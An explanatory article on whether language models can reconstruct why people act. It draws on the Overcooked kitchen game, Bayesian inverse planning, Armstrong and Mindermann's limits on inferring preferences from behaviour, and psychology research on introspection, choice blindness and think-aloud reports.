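# Can Language Models Infer Why a Person Acted? Reconstructing Human Reasoning from Behaviour in Shared Tasks

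## What does it mean to infer why a person acted?

Inferring why a person acted means working back from the action to the beliefs, goals and considerations that led to it. People routinely do this with one another. Researchers now ask whether large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, can do it too, partly because it would be useful for robots and software agents that work with people. Much of the research uses small artificial tasks that leave a record of every move, and one of the most common is a cooking game.

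In *Overcooked*, two cooks share a kitchen and make soup together. Suppose one cook is carrying an onion. The pot is on the far side of a long counter, the other cook is near the pot, and the only way round is a narrow corridor. The first cook puts the onion on the counter and turns away. The cook may be passing it to the partner, who can reach the pot sooner. Or a soup may be ready and the cook needs to put the onion down to pick up a dish, since players can hold only one thing at a time. Or the cook may have meant to carry the onion round, but gave up because the partner seemed about to come down the corridor the other way. The partner sees the same move in each case, but should pick up the onion in the first, leave it alone in the second, and keep out of the corridor in the third.

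### The rules of the kitchen

The research version of the game comes from Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, and reduces the commercial game to onions, dishes and soups. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each soup served earns both players 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense. At each timestep a player can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the player faces. Carroll and colleagues counted the score over 400 timesteps.

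Some smaller rules also matter in the onion example. Each player is limited to one item, according to *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024). If both players try to step onto the same tile, neither moves, according to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024). Both players can also see the whole kitchen, so *REVECA* (2024) classes the game as fully observable. A cook who wrongly thinks the way is blocked is therefore wrong about where the partner is going next, not about a hidden part of the map.

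Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, or layouts, each with its own difficulty:

- Cramped Room: a small shared space where the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages: each cook has a separate side with onions, dishes and a serving area, but one is better placed to fetch onions and the other to serve.
- Coordination Ring: the cooks have to travel between opposite corners without getting in each other's way.
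- Forced Coordination: a counter cuts the kitchen in two. One cook has the onions and dishes, the other has the pots and the serving area, and neither can deliver a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit: a single path runs round a central counter, too narrow for the cooks to pass each other, and handing onions across the counter saves the walk. The onion scene belongs here.

Researchers change the rules of Overcooked to suit their purposes, so scores from two studies may come from rather different games. In the 2024 study of intention prediction, the pot starts cooking by itself when the third onion goes in. In *VS-Bench* (2025), a player has to start it, the soup takes 5 timesteps to cook, and the game lasts 50 timesteps.

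### Predictions, mental states and reasons

Action prediction means forecasting what a person will do or choose, without explaining why. A program could go through many recorded games, count how often players holding an onion at a particular spot put it down, and predict quite well whether the next player will do the same. Carroll and colleagues built such a predictor by behaviour cloning, which learns from recorded play to estimate the probability of each possible next action from the current state of the game. The predictor does not need to represent what the player wants or believes.

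Inferring a mental state goes further, because it attributes to the cook a goal (to fetch a dish) or a belief (that the partner is about to enter the corridor). Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use these in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who attributes that desire and that belief to Steve can explain why he has just left the house, predict where he is going, and arrange to meet him there.

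Cognitive scientists often treat theory of mind as a causal model that links mental states to behaviour. As a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) explains, running the model forward predicts what someone will do, and inverting it recovers their mental states from what they did. Inverting it is hard because several unknowns have to be inferred at once. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models this as a joint inference about what a person believes, wants and has seen. An observer should then use probability to judge how far the onion on the counter supports one explanation over another.

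Even a correct list of the cook's beliefs and goals may not explain why the cook acted. Suppose two cooks both want the soup served quickly and believe that the partner is about to block the corridor. One compares the walk with the handover and picks the handover because of the partner. The other always puts onions on the counter out of habit, and would have done so even if the corridor were empty. The second cook's belief about the partner did not affect the choice. Unlike mental-state inference, reason reconstruction has to identify which beliefs and goals led to the choice and how they combined. It therefore implies something about what the person would have done in different circumstances, which a list of mental states need not do.

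In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues make a related distinction between mental states and mental processes. In their experiments, people watched a character named Alex pause in front of a sliding-block puzzle and then solve it. Alex might have worked out the solution during the pause, remembered it from an earlier attempt, or spent half the time daydreaming. The goal and the moves are the same in each case. They write that such processes "often leave no traces beyond pauses in behavior".

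A partner doesn't always need to know this much. Knowing that the cook meant to pass the onion is enough to decide whether to pick it up. But the partner needs to know what considerations the cook was weighing to guess what the same cook will do in a different kitchen or with a slower partner.

### Working back and simulating forward

Philosophers who hold that people understand each other by imagining themselves in the other's place distinguish two uses of imagination, which Spaulding's *Simulation Theory* calls retrodictive and projective simulation. In retrodictive simulation, I explain what I saw you do by imagining which mental states could have made me do it. In projective simulation, I predict what you will do next by imagining what I would do with your beliefs and desires. The two often work together, since an explanation of your last action can help predict your next one.

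Reason reconstruction is retrodictive, meaning that it starts from a known act and infers the considerations behind it. Its counterpart here is forward simulation, which means imagining how a person in a described situation would reason and what they would then do or judge. In the onion example, a forward question would say that the cook is holding an onion, a soup is ready and the partner is stepping into the corridor, then ask what the cook will think and do.

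Most experiments with language models pose the forward question, though some describe it as if it were the backward one. *Preference Proxies* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023) aims to test whether models can attribute the right mental states and "reasoning mechanisms" to people. Its prompts describe a scene, tell the model to imagine being the human in it, and ask what that human would choose or how they would judge a robot's behaviour, in several cases with a reason. The model therefore predicts a response rather than inferring the reasons behind one that a real person gave. In the mental model prediction task in *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the history of a collaboration and predicts what one participant will be thinking at the next turn. This is also a forward question, because the participant hasn't taken that turn yet.

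*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) includes both forward and backward questions about short stories whose elements can be varied one at a time. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. A model told whether Noor saw the swap can work forward to what she believes or will do. In another story, a pearl diver named Mei spots a promising oyster, but an octopus opens it, shows it to be empty and swims off. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster, and the model has to work backward from her dive to whether she believes there is a pearl inside. The answer is still a single mental state, however, and Mei has hardly any competing considerations to weigh.

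*DialToM* (2026), a benchmark for theory of mind in conversation, sorts earlier tests by whether they require inferring a mental state or predicting behaviour. A model could pass both kinds of test without explaining how the mental state led to the behaviour.

Spaulding distinguishes abstract replication, which only has to reach the same result, from concrete replication, which also has to match the details of the process. A calculator replicates a person's addition of 2 and 3 only abstractly, because it reaches the same answer by quite different steps. A model that correctly predicts the onion on the counter has achieved abstract replication. An account of the cook's reasons must also identify the considerations the cook acted on, but it doesn't have to describe what the cook's neurons did.

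### Stated reasons

The obvious way to find out is to stop the game and ask the cook, who will probably say something like "I was passing it to you". This answer is a rationale, the reasons for an action as somebody states them. The decision process is the considerations and steps that actually produced the choice, whether or not the cook can report them. The two may agree, but a cook who dropped the onion to free a hand, and then saw the partner pick it up, could sincerely remember having meant to pass it.

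Chen and colleagues took care to get close to the reasoning process. Pairs of participants did the Map Task, in which one person describes a route and the other draws it, and briefly recorded what they were thinking at three points during the task. Afterwards they went through their own actions one at a time, with screenshots and the nearest recording to help them. They explained each action aloud, then picked labels for the team's goal, the partner's state of mind and their own reasoning ("repairing mistake or misunderstanding", for example). The dataset thus separately records the action, the reading of the partner, the person's own reasoning and the free explanation. But Chen and colleagues warn that reports given after the event are open to faulty recall and rationalisation, so the dataset holds careful rationales rather than a direct record of the process.

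A model that explains why a person acted may be wrong about the person, and its explanation may also not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Watching a robot and working beside one

In the robot and game studies, the person is usually either an observer, who watches a robot and judges what it does, or a co-actor, who acts in the same space towards a shared goal. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati used both roles.

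For observers, the main concept is explicability. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines it as how close a robot's plan comes to the observer's expectations, given a known goal. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores it by the smallest distance between the robot's plan and any plan the observer would have expected, measured, for example, by cost or by the actions the plans contain. A larger distance means a lower score. Explicability differs from legibility, which is how well the behaviour narrows down the robot's possible goals, and from predictability, which is how well it narrows down the possible plans once the goal is known.

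The standard example is a robot named Fetch, which carries objects from place to place. Fetch has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. An observer who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, move, and put the block down, so the tuck looks pointless. The robot's best plan is therefore inexplicable to the observer, and a high explicability score would not be evidence that a plan was good.

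*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how a robot might ask a language model, before acting, whether a human observer would find its planned behaviour explicable, and revise the plan if the answer is no. The model must judge what the observer would think of the robot, which may well differ from what the model knows about the robot. The action to be explained is the observer's judgement, and the reason for it is a belief, in this case that the robot can move without tucking. A model can predict the judgement correctly but get the reason wrong, for instance by supposing that the observer objects to the delay.

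When the person is a co-actor, their moves give the model more evidence, but the model also has more to get wrong. Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen in which the human stands near a finished soup and the dishes, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. It would be most efficient for the human to turn round and get the onion while the AI serves the soup, but the human will probably grab a dish. An AI that assumes its partner is efficient also heads for a dish, and nobody fetches the onion. For this role, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati asked models to list seven sub-tasks that a human player would think reasonable for the team to pursue.

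### Why a model might answer for a person

Interest in these questions comes partly from preference learning, which fits a model of what a person wants from their comparisons, choices or other feedback. In a common version, a person looks at two stretches of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, an algorithm fits a reward function, which is a rule that scores behaviour, so that the stretches people picked tend to score higher than those they rejected. To do this, it uses a formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of being picked. The robot then trains to score as highly as it can.

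All of this requires human answers, which are slow to collect and cost money. The Map Task sessions of Chen and colleagues lasted 28 minutes on average, and each of the 50 participants received a $25 gift card. The total was $1,250 for 2,987 annotated actions in a single game, not counting the researchers' pay. This is why a human proxy, a model that answers questions in place of the person they were meant for, is appealing. Verma and colleagues (2023) hoped that a proxy could greatly reduce the human's work, but only for preferences that people broadly share. Individual preferences, they point out, change over time, differ from one person to the next, and are sometimes unknown even to the person who has them.

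## Can behaviour alone reveal the reasoning behind it?

Inverse planning infers a person's goal from their actions by inverting a model of how people plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision, in which a viewer recovers a scene from an image. Their example is a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs back. She may be taking an erratic route to her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand.

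### Planning in reverse

The forward half of the theory is a Markov decision problem, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, what each action leads to and what it costs. In the mazes that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used, every step costs a little until the agent reaches its goal, so a sensible agent takes a short path. Real agents don't always pick the best action, so the theory makes better actions more probable instead of certain:

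P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value is what the agent can expect to gain, after costs, by taking the action and planning well from then on. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At zero every action is equally likely, and at high values the agent almost never errs. Researchers call such an agent noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

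P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable each goal was before anyone moved.

To find out whether people reason like this, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed 16 participants animated aliens moving through a maze with three marked goals and a wall. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings depended on the paths available to the alien as well as the one it took. In some mazes, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to one of the goals. When an alien ignored the gap and walked round the wall, participants thought that goal less likely. They drew no such conclusion from the same walk round a solid wall.

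A model that allowed an alien to change its goal on the way had a correlation of 0.97 with these ratings. One that assumed a single fixed goal reached only 0.82, because it could explain a detour only as noise. How much of a person's behaviour looks like error therefore depends on which goals a model allows. However, a crude rule that considered only the alien's latest move scored 0.96, and did badly only where that move was ambiguous but the earlier path made the goal clear.

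The 2017 study by Baker and colleagues added beliefs and perception. A student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants inferred that he most wanted Mexican food, and had thought the Mexican truck would be round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears anywhere in the scene. The model reaches this answer by multiplying four probabilities:

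- that he would have seen what he saw from where he stood;
- that he would have updated his beliefs in this way after seeing it;
- that he would have acted as he did, given those beliefs and his desires;
- and the prior probability of his initial beliefs, his desires and the situation.

Over 73 scenarios, the full model's answers correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student already knew where every truck was did fairly well on desires (0.72), but its answers on beliefs had essentially no correlation with people's (−0.02). A formula based only on the direction of movement did almost as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62).

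All these figures measure agreement with human observers. They are good evidence that people explain each other's behaviour by something like inverse planning, at least in simple mazes, but not that the explanations are correct. A model that matched the observers perfectly would also share any mistakes they made.

### The onion, with numbers

The same method applies to the cook who puts an onion on the counter. Take three possible explanations. The cook is passing the onion to the partner (A), is on the way round to the pot with it (B), or thinks the partner is blocking the path (C). Under B, putting the onion down is a slip, so it's unlikely. Under A and C it is what the cook would usually do. Suppose the three explanations are equally probable at first:

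| Explanation | Prior | Chance of putting the onion down | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passing it | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.47 |
| B: carrying it round | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.06 |
| C: path seems blocked | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.47 |

Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the posterior. One move almost eliminates B but does nothing to separate A from C.

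The chances in the third column depend on β. If the cook has only two options, the chance of putting the onion down is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)), where d is how much better putting it down is than carrying on. With β at 1, a chance of 0.8 means that putting it down is about 1.4 units better, and a chance of 0.1 means that it is about 2.2 units worse. A more erratic cook, with β at 0.5, would put the onion down with probability 0.67 under A and C and 0.25 under B, which would give posteriors of 0.42 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.42 for C. An observer therefore learns less from each action when people act against their own goals more often.

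More observations of the same scene don't help distinguish A from C. If the cook does the same thing again in the same situation, B falls below 0.01, and A and C each rise to just under 0.50. A and C stay equal even after a hundred repetitions, because each repetition multiplies both by 0.8.

A situation in which the two explanations predict different actions helps to tell them apart. Suppose the partner is standing by the pot, well away from the corridor, so the path is visibly clear. A cook who likes to pass onions (explanation A) will still put the next onion on the counter with probability 0.8. A cook who put the last onion down only because the way seemed blocked (explanation C) will probably carry this one round, and the probability of putting it down is perhaps 0.1. If the cook puts the onion on the counter again, the probability of A rises to 0.88 and that of C drops to 0.11. If the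 cook sets off down the corridor, the probability of C rises to 0.74 and that of A drops to 0.16.

The 0.88 is too high, though, because the list of explanations leaves out habit. The cook may always put onions on the counter. If we add habit with the same prior as the others and the same 0.8 chance of producing the action in both scenes, the two observations leave passing and habit at 0.47 each. Telling them apart takes a third scene, in which the partner is nowhere near the pot. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the explanations on the list, so the list has to be written first. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to write it.

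### When nobody knows how the person plans

The calculation also assumed that the cook plans reasonably well. Under explanation A, for instance, a cook who wants to pass the onion usually does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could infer without any such assumption. The paper describes a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those wants into behaviour. Applying p to R gives the policy, which is what the person does in every possible situation. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both p and R.

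Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that every reward function is still compatible with that policy, because for any reward function there is a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. A machine that acts for the person on this basis could incur a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

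This ambiguity is worse than the one between A and C because the rival accounts predict the same action in every kitchen. With A and C, passing the onion and avoiding a blocked path happened to lead to the same action in one kitchen but led to different actions in another.

The natural response is that most of these pairs are absurd, and that a sensible observer would prefer the simplest account that fits. That principle, Occam's razor, works well against many similar impossibility results. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a full description of the thing. They then show that some of the simplest pairs are among the absurd ones. In the kitchen these would be:

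- A cook who wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- A cook who values each move for its own sake, and never looks beyond the next one.
- A cook who dislikes each move and always picks the one they dislike most.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. The absurd pairs are short because they add almost nothing to the policy, while a realistic account has to add a good deal, such as how strongly each of the person's biases acts in each situation.

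Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't separate a realistic account of behaviour from its opposite. One account of a cook is that they want to serve soup and are fairly good at it. The opposite account is that they want to prevent soup from being served, and are exactly as bad at preventing it as they are good at serving it in the first account. Both accounts predict the same moves, and the second, written mathematically, is longer only by a couple of minus signs.

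This argument has two weak points. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, ones that can express a few basic operations briefly. Second, their claim that a realistic account must be longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which they support with examples but don't prove. But the example of the reversed cook doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't tell what someone wants by choosing the simplest account.

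Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. They think it would be extremely hard in practice to use evolution as a substitute, by assuming that human planning worked well in the environments that shaped it. This would also require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, and they are not.

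### Kasparov's win and Armstrong's reply

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't rule out that he was trying to lose and won by mistake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote one of the first papers on inferring rewards from behaviour, thought it ridiculous to take that possibility seriously and doubted that their result matters much in practice. Armstrong reports his objection in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*.

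Armstrong agrees that it would be ridiculous in Kasparov's case. But when he played chess against his young daughter, he tried to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes won by accident because she didn't spot the trick he had left for her. The two games differ in their context, since Kasparov was playing a public match for $700,000 and Armstrong was encouraging his child. An observer has to know what such contexts usually mean to people, and behaviour alone doesn't show even that dollars are worth more than Monopoly money.

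Russell's objection is right about what happens in practice, because people rarely notice that they are assuming anything when they judge that Kasparov wanted to win. But the theorem still holds, since that judgement rests on an assumption that a machine watching only the moves wouldn't have.

Armstrong proposes getting the assumption from a language model, because these models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of which describes what people did and why. He told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that Kasparov had made a slightly inferior queen move against Deep Blue, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The model answered that he definitely did. Armstrong then described the same move in a game against Kasparov's young daughter, and this time the model answered that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

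This is weaker evidence than it looks. The second prompt states that Kasparov "was trying to encourage" his daughter to play, so the model hardly had to infer the goal. One commenter tried the same prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version OpenAI had trained further on human feedback gave sensible answers, whereas the original gave a wide range of creative but unhelpful ones. Any assumptions the model supplied may therefore come partly from OpenAI's choices in that training, as well as from the text.

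Another commenter doubted that text describes goals accurately enough, because people find it harder to put their goals into words than to describe what they did. They suggested using the model to predict what someone with a given goal would do, then inverting the prediction to infer the goal. This is inverse planning with a language model in place of the maze planner.

Armstrong adds the caveat that a language model works on descriptions, and someone has to make sure that its words refer to the right things. In the kitchen, whoever writes the record can build in an explanation before the model sees anything. Writing "the cook passed the onion" already assumes explanation A, while "the cook put the onion on the counter" leaves the explanation open.

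### People in general and this person

A better model than GPT-3 would no doubt read context better, but it would still learn from text a prior about people in general, and the question is usually about one person. Armstrong's reply faces this difficulty however good the model is.

Suppose a model has learned that cooks who put onions on counters are mostly passing them. It gives passing a prior of 0.7, carrying the onion round 0.1 and a blocked path 0.2. After the first onion, the posteriors are 0.77, 0.01 and 0.22. If this cook is in fact worried about collisions, the model is wrong and fairly confident. Watching the same scene again won't correct it, however often it does so, because the odds of passing against a blocked path stay at 3.5 to 1.

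If the path is clear and the cook carries the onion round, the probability of C rises to 0.54 and that of A falls to 0.42, so a single well-chosen observation outweighs the misleading prior. Errors of this kind are not very worrying if the observer can find or arrange the right situation.

Errors about how a person plans are more serious, because rival accounts of the planning can predict the same behaviour in every situation. The prior alone then decides between them, whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann's examples suggest that a general prior will often be a poor guide. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. They ask whether anyone can measure such a bias in an individual rather than a sample. Even if a model has learned of the bias from reports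 of the experiment, it can't infer from them how much of a particular buyer's offer reflects the digits and how much reflects a liking for chocolate.

The writing that models learn from also contains disagreement about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann point to research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and to a study of choices between gambles in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A model may reproduce the majority view, or whichever view the wording of the prompt brings out, and the person in question may hold neither. The errors may also be consistently biased, since there is evidence that models overestimate how rational people are.

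Asking the person would help, but it wouldn't fully reveal their reasoning. People don't notice some of their own biases, and their accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. This is an argument about where Armstrong's reply is likely to fail, not an experimental finding. His proposal therefore seems strongest where the context makes the goal obvious to almost anyone, as it did in Kasparov's match, and weakest for someone who makes decisions in an unusual way.

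### Inferring how far ahead someone thinks

Some researchers infer the planner from data, within limits that they set in advance. The usual formula with β isn't much use for this, because it makes the probability of an action depend on how good the action is and ignores how hard that would be to discover. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. In one maze, the route to the orange star is easy to find, and the agent takes it. In another, the route is just as long but harder to work out, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. No single value of β explains the change, because each star is worth the same in both mazes. An agent that can look only a few steps ahead would behave this way.

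Their model therefore gives each agent a budget, which is how much computation it does before it acts. The probability of an action becomes a sum over possible budgets:

P(action) = Σ P(budget | agent) × P(action | goal, budget)

Many planning methods improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. With such a method, a search that looks 20 moves ahead also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets, so trying every budget doesn't require a separate search for each.

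Jacob, Gupta and Andreas first tested the idea on five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead in a maze. Their model recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A model that inferred β instead predicted 20%, and its estimates of β did not differ significantly between the five agents. The test favoured their model, because the simulated agents planned exactly as it assumed.

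For human chess players, a harder case, the budget is the number of steps by which a search program extends its tree of possible continuations before choosing a move. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas grouped players by rating and predicted 44.17% of their moves. The best earlier method, which fits how far players depart from their first instinct, predicted 43.77%, and a model that imitated players without search predicted 42.06%. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, players facing stronger opponents, and players with more time to think.

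The budget model hardly improved the predictions, but the budgets it inferred varied much as one would expect real thinking to vary. The result was similar in a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out. The budget there was the number of rounds of reasoning about the listener that a speaker did. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, the budget model's accuracy was 84.0%, against 83.9% for the model with β. But the budget model inferred that the weakest players described colours literally, while the stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret the words. Models with very different accounts of how people decide can therefore predict actions almost equally well.

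Nobody measured what the chess players were thinking, so there is only indirect evidence that the budgets describe their reasoning. Each budget also describes a group of players with similar ratings or time limits, not an individual. The chess model assumes that everyone wants to win. If it were applied to Armstrong's games against his daughter, it would probably classify him as a weak player who didn't think very far ahead.

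The same method could apply to the cooks. A cook who plans only a few moves ahead will put the onion on the counter when that saves steps immediately, while one who plans the whole soup will also do it when the benefit comes later, such as by keeping the corridor free for a partner who will soon need to bring a dish. An observer could tell them apart by watching both cooks in kitchens where the benefit is immediate and in kitchens where it comes later, as long as both want the soup served quickly.

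## How can anyone check an account of a person's reasons?

To score a language model's account of why the cook put the onion down, researchers need something to compare it with. The cook's own explanation would be good enough if people generally knew why they acted, but psychologists have argued for half a century about how often they do.

### People who give the wrong reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Another 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right.

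The shoppers overlooked something that had influenced them, but people also credit things that had no influence. In another of the studies, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Both versions had practically the same emotional impact, with average ratings less than 0.1 apart on a 7-point scale. But 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

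Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked why they did or felt something, they judge what would be a plausible cause, often without consulting any memory of what went on in their minds. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may only have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody they disliked was there. On this view, people's explanations are right when the real cause happens to be plausible, and a stranger who knows the situation should do equally well.

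Nisbett tested this with a colleague, Bellows. Participants read a woman's job application and rated her in four ways. The experimenters varied five details, including her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants then judged how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the application guessed how details of that kind would affect them. The table gives the correlations between the group averages:

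| Rating | Participants' reports with the real effects | Participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were right about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, and so were the observers (0.98). On the other ratings, both groups gave much the same wrong answers. Critics have since disputed the statistics, and a reanalysis of this study found evidence that participants had some access to their own reasoning.

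Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They do not conclude that people can never report their reasons accurately. People might do better if an experimenter coached them to watch their own thoughts and then interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

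### Explaining a choice they didn't make

The stockings study shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which individual shoppers were influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

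Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, three of which involved a swap. They noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those they claimed afterwards to have noticed. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot. Some participants justified their choice by citing a feature found only in the face they had rejected. Others described the face they had actually chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. People noticed no more than half of the swaps, even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit.

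Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. The name may overstate the effect, because people can notice a swap and not report it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupils in two such experiments, since pupils widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported the swap. Some of the comparisons involve very few people, in one case only 11.

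Secretly altering a person's answer also seems to leave their memory of the original intact. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces on a 10-point scale, then altered some of the ratings by three points before asking for reasons. Participants missed about 41% of the alterations. But when they later tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials.

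People are therefore probably less blind to their own choices than the first experiments suggested, but their explanations are no better as evidence. Someone who notices the swap and politely explains a choice they didn't make has still given a reason that played no part in their actual choice. A researcher who records that explanation as the correct answer will mark a model wrong for naming the real reason.

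### Thinking aloud

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) replied to Nisbett and Wilson that the reliability of what people say depends on when and how researchers ask. People who think aloud put into words some of what is in their short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to at any moment. Ericsson and Simon argue that this slows people down slightly but doesn't change the course of their thinking, as long as nobody asks them to explain themselves. To explain themselves, they have to look for reasons they may not have been thinking about. Reports given immediately after a short task can also be reliable, because some of what was in short-term memory is still there.

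The form of the question also matters. If an experimenter asks whether the cook was trying to free a hand, the cook could say yes without remembering anything. A cook who mutters "soup's ready, need a dish" while putting the onion down gives much better evidence.

Ericsson and Simon find that many of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review broke these conditions. The questions often came too late, or people could answer them by guessing. Some questions were about things that had never been in memory, such as how a reader would have reacted to a different version of a story. By contrast, when participants in a card-sorting experiment stated their rule before each move, they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

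The two sides disagree less than they seem to. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, a shopper thinking aloud would probably not have mentioned the position of the stockings either, since shoppers were unlikely to be attending to it. Thinking aloud should therefore produce fewer false reasons, but it will still miss influences that the person never noticed and steps that have become automatic with practice. A cook who has played a hundred games may say nothing about putting the onion down, but that doesn't show that the cook had no reason.

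The method went out of fashion largely because someone had to transcribe and classify every recording. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) automated most of this work. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings. A language model then converted each transcript into a graph of the calculations the person had tried, and a program checked the graph for errors, such as using a number that wasn't available.

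Two of the researchers each coded the same 50 trials by hand, taking more than eight hours on average to finish the set. At that rate, coding all 4,947 usable trials would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they chose, coded them all in under two hours for $74. Its graphs matched the human coders' graphs less closely than the coders' graphs matched each other, so using the model lost some accuracy.

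Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether thinking aloud had changed how participants reasoned. Participants who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, while a silent group solved 53% of the same problems and was about seven seconds faster on average. The difference in success could be due to chance. The same problems were hard for both groups, so there was no sign that speaking had changed how people approached them.

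Participants solved only 20% of the problems that required division, and according to the transcripts, 47% of those who failed them never tried dividing. Wrong answers alone don't show whether someone never thought of division or divided the wrong numbers. The transcripts are still incomplete, because a person may have considered division without mentioning it. Nearly a fifth of the original 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the task.

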